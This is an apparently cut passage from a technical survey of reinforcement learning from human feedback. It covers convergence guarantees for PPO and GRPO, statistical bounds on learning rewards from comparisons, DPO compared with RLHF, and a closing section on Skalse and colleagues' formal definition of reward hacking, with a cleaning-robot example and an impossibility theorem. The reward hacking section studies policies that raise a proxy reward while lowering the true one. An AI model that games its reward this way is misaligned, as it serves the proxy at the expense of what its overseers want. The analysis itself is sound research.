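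F = 16R²G²A² · min(1, S/(4B)) + 8G²A²κ(1 + √H)² + 8G²A²κ(1 + 1/δ)².

The three terms come, in order, from batch reuse, policy drift and clipping. G bounds the gradient of a token's log-probability, and A bounds the advantage estimates. S is the number of possible pairs of a prompt and a complete response, and B is the number of pairs in a batch.

The clipping factor in F is the square of a bound on the total weight w of the tokens that clipping can remove. Clipping can remove a token only if its ratio is at least δ away from 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |w − 1| is at most √(2κ), so at most a share √(2κ)/δ of the tokens can be that far from 1. Their total weight is at most their share plus the average of |w − 1|, and therefore at most √(2κ) · (1 + 1/δ).

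Halving the clipping range from δ = 0.2 to δ = 0.1 raises (1 + 1/δ)² from 36 to 121, which makes the clipping term about 3.4 times as large if κ is held fixed. In practice, a narrower range may keep the policy closer to π_old. The clipping term is also part of an upper bound, so its increase does not prove that narrower clipping causes more bias. Drift matters more for long responses because its factor, (1 + √H)², is 121 for 100 tokens and about 1,064 for 1,000.

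These floors are high. If A also bounds the true advantages, the squared gradient cannot exceed G²A², so any larger bound is useless. With 100-token responses and δ = 0.2, the drift and clipping terms alone exceed G²A² unless κ is below about 0.0002. The batch term alone exceeds it for any feasible batch, since S is vastly larger than B. For critics that store a separate value for every state, Su and colleagues replace S with counts of states and actions, but those are also far too large for a language model.

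Critic error also biases the policy's updates, and each policy update changes what the critic should predict. The theorem accounts for this feedback by dividing the whole bound by 1 − ρ, where ρ is proportional to the squared ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's. The theorem requires ρ < 1, so the critic usually has to take larger steps than the policy. At λ = 1, ρ is zero, so this restriction disappears.

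Su and colleagues use a two-time-scale schedule to make the whole bound shrink to zero as the number of updates, T, grows. The policy's step size scales as T^(−3/5) and the critic's as T^(−2/5). The KL limit must shrink as T^(−2/5), and the batch must grow at least as fast as T^(2/5). The average squared gradient is then O(T^(−2/5)). Halving the gradient's length means quartering its square, which takes 32 times as many updates and, in the finite-response version of the theorem, 128 times as many fresh responses. If the KL limit and batch size are fixed, the errors in F remain however long training lasts.

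The result is about stationary points, not the best policy, so it does not rule out the near-stationary policy described earlier, which almost always gives A.

Su and colleagues ran their experiments on chains of two and eight binary choices. On the eight-step chain with 64 updates per batch, clipping lowered the final return by 0.3% to 0.6%. A slow critic led to a slightly better policy than a fast one despite much larger prediction errors, so a more accurate critic does not always improve the policy.

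### A variant that reaches the global optimum

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2024) proves global convergence for a variant of PPO, at a rate of O(1/√T) for the best of T iterates when neural networks represent the policy and values. Su and colleagues point out that this variant constructs a target policy by mirror descent and then fits a network to it, which is not how PPO updates a policy.

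Huang and colleagues' PPO-Lite algorithm is closer to current practice. It treats a whole response as one action and uses rewards in place of estimated advantages. In each round, the latest policy π_t generates a batch, and the algorithm maximises the clipped objective minus β · KL(π ‖ π_t). The penalty therefore pulls the new policy towards π_t, not towards the pretrained model.

PPO-Lite reaches the global optimum for softmax policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, provided that the reward is also a weighted sum of those features. The numbers of gradient steps and samples needed to come within ε of the maximum grow as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. Both are also proportional to the average, over prompts, of one divided by the pretrained model's probability of giving an optimal response, which is a measure of the model's coverage. In this setting, the KL penalty alone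 keeps the probability ratios within the clipping range, so clipping never takes effect.

Clipping matters in the more general theorem, where the ratios may grow large. Without it, a single response with a positive reward and a ratio of 1,000 could dominate the average over a batch. Clipping caps that response's contribution, so the necessary batch size depends on the chosen range and not on the ratios themselves. Clipping helps statistically, but it may make the optimisation harder, because the objective has kinks at the edges of the range. The KL penalty makes the optimisation tractable. The general theorem assumes that some procedure solves each round accurately enough, and its guarantee covers the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps.

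Su and colleagues treat clipping as a source of error, but in PPO-Lite it does not change the optimum. The clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one, and the clipping range is just wide enough for the two to be equal at each round's target policy, so that policy still maximises the clipped objective. With β equal to the largest absolute reward, the range runs from e^(−2) to e², or from 0.14 to 7.4. Lowering the upper end to 1.2 would require a β eleven times as large and eleven times as many rounds.

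The optimum is still the optimum for the reward used in training, even if that reward is wrong. In the three-response example with β = 1, PPO needs at most 53 accurately solved rounds to bring the proxy reward within 0.1 of its maximum. Any policy that close has a true reward of at most 0.5, which is below the reference policy's 0.54.

### Step sizes when answers are right or wrong

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers often use it when a program can mark answers right or wrong, as in mathematics. In that case, the average reward is the success rate J.

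The analysis by Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, simplifies GRPO to one unclipped update per batch. Let g⁺ be the average gradient of log π over the right responses to a prompt and g⁻ the average over the wrong ones. They call g⁺ − g⁻ the gradient gap, and it gives the direction of the policy gradient:

∇J = J(1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻).

Suppose an update moves the parameters a distance η along a unit vector v, and let m be the inner product of v with the gradient gap. The log-odds of success then change by mη, with an error of at most cη², where c depends on the size and smoothness of the gradients of log π. If η is at most m/(2c), the log-odds rise by at least mη/2. If m also stays above some positive constant, a suitable fixed step size makes the failure rate fall exponentially.

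Larger steps can make training fail even when their direction is good. Suk and Duan construct a case in which m is always positive, yet the success rate falls at every update and tends to zero. The step sizes that cause this collapse scale with m in the same way as the safe ones, but the constants in the two results differ by a factor of more than 500, so the theory does not show precisely where steps become unsafe.

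A step that favours right responses on average can still lower the odds of success if it is too large. Suppose a step of size η raises the logit of every right response by 0.1η. Among the wrong responses, half of the probability belongs to responses whose logits rise by η and half to responses whose logits fall by η. The step then multiplies the odds of success by e^(0.1η)/cosh(η), which is 1.005 for η = 0.1 but only 0.72 for η = 1, because the wrong responses that gain probability gain more than the other wrong ones lose. Suk and Duan consider this plausible for language models, whose wrong answers are usually more varied than their right ones.

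At the token level, the safe step size shrinks in proportion to response length, which may explain why dividing by length stabilises GRPO. It also shrinks roughly as 1 − J as the success rate J approaches 1, whereas GRPO's effective step shrinks only as √(J(1 − J)). The ratio of GRPO's step to the safe one therefore grows as √(J/(1 − J)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest this may be why success rates sometimes level off below 100%. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose with the accumulated value of mη much as the theory predicts. This supports the link between alignment and progress, but the experiment did not test the collapse threshold.

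### The distance from language-model training

Language-model training differs from the procedure in each of these analyses. Developers commonly normalise advantages within a batch and use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and the theorem of Su and colleagues covers neither. The theorem also requires critic targets to be computed from actual rewards, without the critic's own predictions. Döring and colleagues replace PPO's one-sided clipping with a rule that drops a token whenever its ratio leaves the range on either side, and they omit the KL penalty. They describe their constants as huge, and as useful for understanding structure rather than for choosing settings.

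PPO-Lite includes a KL penalty and has a global guarantee, but it clips the ratio of the whole response, while PPO for language models normally clips token by token. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.05, every token is below the usual limit of 1.2, but the ratios multiply to 131 for the whole response, far above PPO-Lite's limit of 7.4. PPO-Lite's end-to-end guarantee also assumes fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a whole network changes them. Huang and colleagues consider DeepSeek's training procedures and a method called ProRL to be the closest practical relatives. These combine clipping with a KL penalty towards a reference policy that is periodically updated.

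## Guarantees that include learning the reward from comparisons

The guarantees for policy gradient and PPO apply to a given reward function. In RLHF, that function is estimated from a finite set of human comparisons. Its errors at both the best policy and the learned policy affect the loss in true reward. Statistical theory can bound these errors if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a single true reward r, and r lies in the class of functions that developers fit.

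### How fast the reward error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and reward learning fits only the weights θ. They show that with n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

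root-mean-square error ≤ (C/s) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The error is measured on the reward difference between two responses and averaged over the pairs in the data. C is a constant, and s is the smallest slope of σ over the allowed range of reward differences.

The proof compares the gradient of the average log-likelihood at the true weights with the log-likelihood's curvature. That gradient is an average of n independent noise terms with mean zero, so its size is about √(d/n). The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least s in every direction that the comparisons cover. The gradient is zero at the fitted weights, so they are at most about √(d/n) divided by s from the true weights.

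The bound depends heavily on the slope, which is 0.20 at a reward difference of 1 but 0.0066 at a difference of 5, where raters agree more than 99% of the time and their choices give little information about the exact size of the gap. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2. If differences can be as large as 5, the bound is about 30 even before multiplying by C, which is too large to be useful. The dependence on n is more informative than the absolute numbers, since four times as many comparisons halve the error bound.

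The bound concerns differences in reward because comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them repeatedly determines the weight of the second feature, and so the difference between the two rewards. It provides no information about the weight of the first feature, so the uncertainty about either reward alone is unlimited. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure every policy relative to a reference feature vector v, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

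### Coverage and pessimism

Let φ_π be the average features of the responses that policy π gives, and let Σ be the average, over the compared pairs, of the outer product of their feature difference with itself. The error in the policy's estimated reward, relative to v, is at most the root-mean-square error on the data times

U(π) = √((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)).

U measures coverage. It is small if the data contain many comparisons along the direction from v to φ_π, and infinite if they contain none.

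In the three-response example, suppose each response has its own feature and raters compare pairs drawn from the reference policy. Relative to A, U is 2.5 for the policy that always gives B and 7.1 for the policy that always gives C, so estimating C's reward as accurately as B's takes about eight times as many comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, only about 18 are between C and A, and the standard error of C's estimated reward is about 0.47. An overestimate as large as the one in the example would then occur by chance in one or two of every hundred datasets. A language model has very many rare responses, so some of them will be overrated.

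Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this ruins the obvious method, which is to fit the reward and give the response with the highest estimate. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and there are four responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3, but the rater prefers it with probability 27%. When that happens, the fitted weight of the first feature is usually positive, which places response 1 above response 4 and response 2 above response 3. The greedy policy then gives response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in true reward. Overall, its expected loss is at least 0.1 however large n is.

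A pessimistic method avoids this failure. It considers every θ within the error bound of the estimate, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. This amounts to subtracting a penalty, the error bound times U(π), from each policy's estimated value. In the example, U is about √n for responses 1 and 2, because only one of the n comparisons involved the feature they depend on. The √n cancels the 1/√n in the error bound, so their penalty never shrinks. For response 4, U is close to 1, so the penalty vanishes as n grows. The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

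No rater saw response 4. The method infers its value from the comparisons between responses 1 and 2, which differ by the same feature, so the method's success depends on the linear model being right. The counterexample is also artificial, because the data contain only one comparison between responses 2 and 3 even as n grows. If such comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, the greedy policy would eventually succeed too. However, real datasets contain many responses that appear only once.

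The general argument uses the three-part split of the loss in true reward. With high probability, a pessimistic estimate is no higher than the truth for any policy, so the error at the learned policy is zero or negative. The optimisation error is zero if training finds the policy that maximises the pessimistic estimate. The remaining term is the error at the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. Without pessimism, they would have to cover any policy that training might produce. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives another reason why the error at the learned policy is hard to bound directly. The estimated reward and the policy depend on the same data, so a response's estimated reward and its probability under the policy are not independent.

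Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage. They see their analysis as a reason to keep the policy close to the original model, as InstructGPT's training does. The KL penalty is only a rough substitute for pessimism, because the penalty on a response that the reference policy rarely gives is the same whether raters have judged that response a thousand times or never.

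### General reward functions and whole responses

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to general classes of reward functions, such as neural networks. The extended method keeps every function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses. The bound has the same form as before, except that a measure of the size of the class replaces d, and the coverage coefficient becomes the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of the error at the target policy to the root-mean-square error on the data.

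The coefficient is zero when the target is the reference distribution, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as that distribution, however poor the coverage is elsewhere. If the reference is the distribution that generated the data, this means the policy does no worse than the data. The guarantee still requires the class to contain r, and finding the policy is computationally hard in general.

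If the class contains every possible function, the coverage coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio between the target policy's probability for a response and the data's. This ratio is a product over tokens, so it can grow exponentially with the response's length. Classical results for numerical rewards at every step need only per-step coverage, which is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of being in a given state and taking a given action and the data's. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough when raters compare whole trajectories. Even if the true reward is a sum over steps, some problems with good per-step coverage leave a constant loss however many comparisons one collects.

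Later work has found exceptions to this pattern. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 method that uses feedback on whole trajectories to estimate rewards for each step. The amount of data it needs depends on per-step coverage. This helps little with language models, because their state includes all the tokens so far. At the last token, the state and action together are the whole response, so the per-step ratio is as large as the ratio for whole responses.

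### Faster rates with a KL penalty

The bounds so far shrink as 1/√n. With a KL penalty, the loss can shrink as 1/n, provided that one counts the penalty in the loss. The identity for the penalised objective shows why. Applied to the true reward, it gives

J(r, π_best) − J(r, π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_best).

If π̂ is the exact optimum for the proxy, its log-odds between two responses differ from those of π_best by the proxy's error in their reward difference, divided by β. For small errors, the divergence between the two policies is about Var(r̂ − r)/(2β²), so the loss is about Var(r̂ − r)/(2β), where the variance is over responses from π_best. Reward errors of order 1/√n therefore cause a loss of only about 1/(βn).

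The approximation holds only when the errors are small relative to β. In the three-response example, the errors for A, B and C are 0, −0.2 and 1. They lower the penalised objective by 0.008 when β = 1 and by 0.39 when β = 0.1.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, establish the corresponding rate for online learning, in which the learner chooses responses and receives new feedback on them. On some problems, any algorithm needs at least on the order of min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) times the logarithm of the size of the reward class in samples to come within ε of the optimum. The penalty therefore helps only when ε is smaller than β. Their algorithm first samples from the reference policy to get a rough reward estimate, then samples from the policy that is optimal for that estimate. It matches the 1/(βε) rate for small ε if the reference policy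 covers all responses well. The first stage needs a number of samples proportional to D²/β², where D² is the largest ratio between the squared error on any one response and the average squared error under the reference policy. For a single prompt and unrestricted rewards, D² is one divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 100 in the example and extremely large for long responses.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition. It bounds the regret, here the sum over T rounds of J(r, π_best) − J(r, π_t), at a rate of log T, where earlier bounds grew as √T. The bound is proportional to 1/β and to the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is roughly how many times a new response can still be surprising given the data so far. The algorithm uses optimistic reward estimates. This makes sense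 online, where the algorithm tries an overrated response, receives feedback on it and corrects the estimate. With a fixed dataset, no new feedback corrects the estimate, so pessimism is safer.

That theorem assumes a noisy numerical score for each response. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves the first logarithmic bound for comparisons, as a by-product of work on privacy. It also proves a 1/n rate for a fixed dataset that covers only the best policy. In the paper's setting, a mechanism randomly flips some of the raters' answers before the learner sees them. If it flips 10% of them, the effective sample size is (1 − 2 · 0.1)² = 64% of the actual one. This calculation requires a known flipping rate, and the rate of ordinary rater mistakes is not known.

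| Work | Feedback | Coverage needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* | Fixed set of comparisons | Best policy | Loss of order 1/√n |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | New scores or comparisons | All responses | Loss of order 1/n |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | New scores | None | Regret of order log T |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed set of comparisons | Best policy | Loss of order 1/n |
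| Wu and colleagues | New comparisons | None | Regret of order log T |

All of these results measure regret using the true reward minus the penalty, so the true reward forgone can grow linearly even when regret is logarithmic. In the example with β = 0.1, a learner that knew the true reward exactly would use π_best from the start and have zero regret. It would still earn 0.032 less true reward per round than a policy that always gives B, or about 32,000 less over a million rounds.

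The guaranteed rate is also slower for reward alone, without the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in average true reward between π_best and π̂ to √(loss/(2β)), so a loss of order 1/n guarantees only that this difference is at most of order 1/√n. Wu and colleagues note that earlier private methods, judged without the penalty, also have a 1/√n rate.

### Reward learning compared with DPO

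DPO fits the policy to the comparisons directly and so has no separate reward error. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare it with RLHF in a setting simple enough to analyse both. Rewards are weighted sums of d_R features. Policies are log-linear, which means that their logits are weighted sums of d_P features. The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. They measure the loss in true reward without the penalty, relative to the best possible policy:

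| Source of loss | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | β · KL(optimal policy ‖ π_ref) | Same |
| Finite data | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Stopping after t steps | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | (1/β) · (1 − β/n)^t |
| True reward outside the class | ε_app | β · KL(best log-linear policy ‖ π_best) |

The entries leave out constants and logarithms. With β set to √(d_P/n), DPO's data term becomes √(d_P/n), so the comparison depends on the number of features. RLHF has the advantage if the reward is simpler than the policy, which Nika and colleagues consider more likely in multi-step problems.

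The optimisation error decays exponentially for both methods. The RLHF analysis covers gradient-based reward fitting followed by a version of natural policy gradient, and the DPO analysis covers plain gradient descent. Exponential decay can still be slow. With 100,000 comparisons, the reward-fitting term takes about 69,000 steps to halve, and DPO's term takes ten times as long if β is 0.1. These are upper bounds, so actual training may be much faster.

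The last row gives the bounds without assuming that the true reward lies in the fitted class. If the best linear fit is ε_app away from the true reward, RLHF's bound contains a constant of that size, which neither more data nor more training removes. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid a constant error by lowering β as the data grow. This works only if the divergence in DPO's term does not grow too fast as β falls. By the identity above, that term equals the amount by which the best log-linear policy falls short of π_best on the penalised objective. As β goes to zero, this shortfall tends to the gap in true reward between the best log-linear policy and the best policy overall. Tuning β therefore removes the error only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies, so DPO needs an assumption about policies in place of the one about rewards.

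DPO also needs coverage, because its loss depends only on the ratio of probabilities within each compared pair. Suppose raters compare only A and B in the running example. Halving the probabilities of both and giving the remainder to C raises C's probability from 1% to about 50% without changing the loss. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* concludes more generally that DPO needs unlimited data covering all prompts and responses to converge to the best policy. In RLHF, the KL penalty acts on the policy's own responses, so it at least discourages such a shift.

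### When DPO and RLHF agree

The usual justification for DPO is that it optimises the same objective as RLHF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that this holds only under a condition on the reference policy. For every compared pair, with y₁ the response that raters prefer,

log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) > −(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The condition ensures that π_best gives y₁ a higher probability than y₂. It fails if the reference policy gives the worse response so much more probability that the reward difference cannot offset it at the chosen β. In the example, B is better than A by 0.5, but the reference policy gives A ten times as often, so the condition holds only if β is below 0.22. With β = 1, π_best gives A 85% of the time and B 14%.

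According to the paper, DPO can get stuck when the condition fails. A policy can reduce the loss by raising B's probability relative to the reference policy while still favouring A. The weight of a comparison that B wins also falls as B's probability rises. With β = 1, the weight drops from 0.5 at the reference policy to 0.09 when the two responses are equally likely. The paper proposes constrained preference optimisation, which adds constraints that push the policy to favour the preferred response outright.

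The claim that the two objectives are equivalent only under this condition is too strong for the idealised case. With unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons and an unrestricted policy, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implied reward differences match the true ones, and that policy is π_best whether or not the condition holds. The condition determines whether this shared optimum ranks each pair as the raters do. The paper also notes that RLHF's optimum, too, favours the worse response when the condition fails.

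The methods can also differ because data is finite. If each pair appears only once, DPO can always reduce its loss further by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites a 2024 finding by Fisch and co-authors that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity, which often produces policies that give almost no probability even to preferred responses.

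### When the preference model is wrong

Everything so far assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and in particular that σ is the link function, which converts a reward difference into a preference probability. If the link function is wrong, the learned reward is wrong even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model nine times out of ten and otherwise pick at random. We compare two responses, with true rewards of 1 and 5, each against a response with reward 0, and fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The fitted rewards are 0.89 and 2.82, so the larger gap shrinks much more than the smaller one. Now consider a steady policy that always earns 1, and a risky policy that earns 5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has a higher average true reward (1.25 compared with 1) but a lower average fitted reward (0.71 compared with 0.89). The fitted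 rewards still rank the three responses correctly, so a policy that can choose the best response is unaffected. The error matters when the policy must weigh uncertain outcomes, or gains on some prompts against losses on others.

One response is to estimate the policy gradient directly from comparisons, without a reward model, as Zhang and Ying (2025) do in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. Their algorithm, ZPG, shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and samples N pairs of responses, one from the shifted policy and one from the original. M raters judge each pair, and the algorithm uses the inverse of the link function to convert the share who prefer the shifted policy's response into a reward difference. The average difference shows how much the shift improves or worsens the policy. Unlike DPO's formula,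 this method also works when the environment responds unpredictably to the policy's actions.

ZPG approaches a stationary point at a rate of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

up to constants, where d is now the number of policy parameters, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of updates. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the middle term is small only if M is much larger than d⁴, or about 10³⁹ raters per pair. The method also still requires a known link function.

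The same researchers remove that requirement with an algorithm called ZSPO. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, use only the sign of the difference between the two policies. If raters tend to favour the shifted policy, the parameters move in its direction, and otherwise they move the opposite way. The size of the preference does not matter, so the algorithm never needs to invert the link function. The length of the gradient is then bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by

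√d · (√(H/T) + max(1/σ′(0), 1)/N^(1/4) + √ε_D).

Here N is the number of comparisons per update, σ′(0) is the slope of the unknown link function at zero, and D is the number of responses in each batch that raters compare. The last term reflects the limits of what raters can distinguish. It shrinks only with larger batches, not with more updates or comparisons.

Batches are necessary because the majority's choice between single responses can favor the policy with the lower average reward. Even if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they prefer the steady policy's response to the risky policy's 55% of the time, although the risky policy has a higher average reward. With batches of 100 responses, the risky policy's batch has the higher average reward about 85% of the time. ZSPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing the link function, but it does require raters to judge whole batches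 by their total value. It also guarantees convergence only to a stationary point.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose a link function depends only on reward differences and gives two responses with equal rewards a 50% chance each of being preferred. Then if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, most must prefer A to C. Groups of people can violate this. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the penalised optimum is the reference policy.

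Nash learning from human feedback, which Zhang and Ying discuss in their ZSPO paper, replaces the reward with a game between policies. It seeks a policy whose responses raters prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. In the cycle, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

Zhang and Ying object that these methods do not aim to maximise reward, and that nobody has characterised how much reward they give up. Raters prefer the steady policy in a majority of comparisons, even though it earns less reward on average. The objection assumes that a true reward exists. If preferences are cyclic, there is none, and the loss that the theorems in this section bound is undefined.

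## The definition of reward hacking and the impossibility theorem

Bounds on reward learning describe a proxy that approaches the true reward as raters supply more comparisons. In an actual training run, however, the proxy is fixed and somewhat wrong. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when it is safe to optimise such a proxy. They first asked the simpler question of when raising the proxy reward could lower the true reward. If training can choose from a rich enough set of policies, this is almost always possible. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return.

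### Hackable pairs

The definition starts from an environment, which is an MDP without its reward function, and a set Π of policies that training might produce. Let V(r, π) be the expected discounted return of policy π under reward r, with no KL penalty. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ are hackable relative to Π and the environment if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

V(r₁, π) < V(r₁, π′) and V(r₂, π) > V(r₂, π′).

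Two rewards are unhackable on Π if they never rank two policies in Π in opposite orders. They are equivalent on Π if they rank its policies in the same order, ties included. A reward is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same return under it. Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair that includes a trivial reward. Skalse and colleagues looked for other unhackable pairs, in which two policies may tie under one reward but not under the other.

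In the three-response example, always giving C earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while always giving B earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 1. The proxy and the true reward are therefore hackable relative to any set that contains both policies. Relative to the policies that never give C, they are equivalent, because both returns rise with the share of B. Judging whether a reward model is safe in this sense therefore requires knowing which policies training could reach.

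The definition does not mention a training algorithm. Skalse and colleagues take optimisation to mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it finds the optimum. They justify this on the grounds that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are often erratic. Unhackability would therefore be a very strong guarantee, since no increase in proxy return could lower the true return, however the policy was trained.

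### The cleaning robot

Their main illustration is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table gives the return of each of the eight possible policies under the true reward and under two proxies that leave rooms out.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
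| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable. To raise the proxy return, the robot must clean at least one more of the other two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Stopping cleaning the kitchen lowers the true return by only 1, so the true return cannot fall overall. The proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

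A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The pair is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, though they are worth only 2.5.

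Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that omissions are harmless when everything omitted matters less than any single thing that remains. The rule is only roughly right. If the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1.5 and the proxy omits the last, cleaning only the first room scores higher than cleaning the other two on the proxy (3 against 2) but lower on the true reward (3 against 3.5). They acknowledge that they found no simple rule, even for this robot.

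The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot never randomises. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans just the attic half the time and nothing the other half has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Language models sample their responses, so the case with randomised policies is the one that applies to them.

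### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. If Π contains an open set of policies, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial on Π are either equivalent on Π or hackable relative to it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities that keeps each state's probabilities summing to one gives another policy in the set. Every policy in an open set therefore gives every action positive probability, since a probability of zero cannot be lowered.

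The proof relies on the fact that return is linear in visit counts. If μ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, then

V(r, π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · r(s, a).

Return is usually not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent in a corridor goes left with probability p at each of two steps and earns 1 only for going left twice. Its return is p², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, where a linear return would be 0.5. But p² is also the expected number of times the agent goes left at the second step after going left at the first, and the return is linear in that count. For a single prompt, the visit counts are the response probabilities.

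The next step shows that small changes in policy can produce any small change in visit counts that the environment permits. Visit counts must satisfy a balance condition, since the visits to each state equal its share of starts plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Take the counts of a policy in the open set and change them slightly without violating this condition. The policy that produces the new counts is

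π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_a′ μ(s, a′).

The denominator is positive because a policy that gives every action positive probability visits every reachable state. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) points out that both the map from policies to visit counts and its inverse are rational functions (ratios of polynomials). Both maps are therefore continuous here, and a small enough change in the counts gives a policy still in the open set. Skalse and colleagues use the invariance of domain theorem from topology for the same purpose.

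The rest of the proof uses only the properties of linear functions. Among the permitted changes in visit counts, each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Let u₁ and u₂ be these directions for r₁ and r₂, each of length 1. They exist because neither reward is trivial. Suppose they differ by an angle α > 0, and move the visit counts a short way in the direction u₁ − u₂. The return under r₁ changes in proportion to u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos α, which is positive. The return under r₂ changes in proportion to u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = cos α − 1, which is negative, so the pair is hackable. If a pair is unhackable, u₁ and u₂ must therefore be the same. V(r₂, π) then equals a positive multiple of V(r₁, π) plus a constant for every policy π, so the two rewards are equivalent.

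In the three-response example, the reference policy gives every response positive probability, so all small changes are possible. Moving 0.005 of probability from B to C raises the average proxy reward by 0.005 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.001 and lowers the average true reward by 0.005 × (1 − 0) = 0.005. The directions u₁ and u₂ are 113 degrees apart, so 113/180, or 63%, of the directions that raise the proxy return lower the true return.

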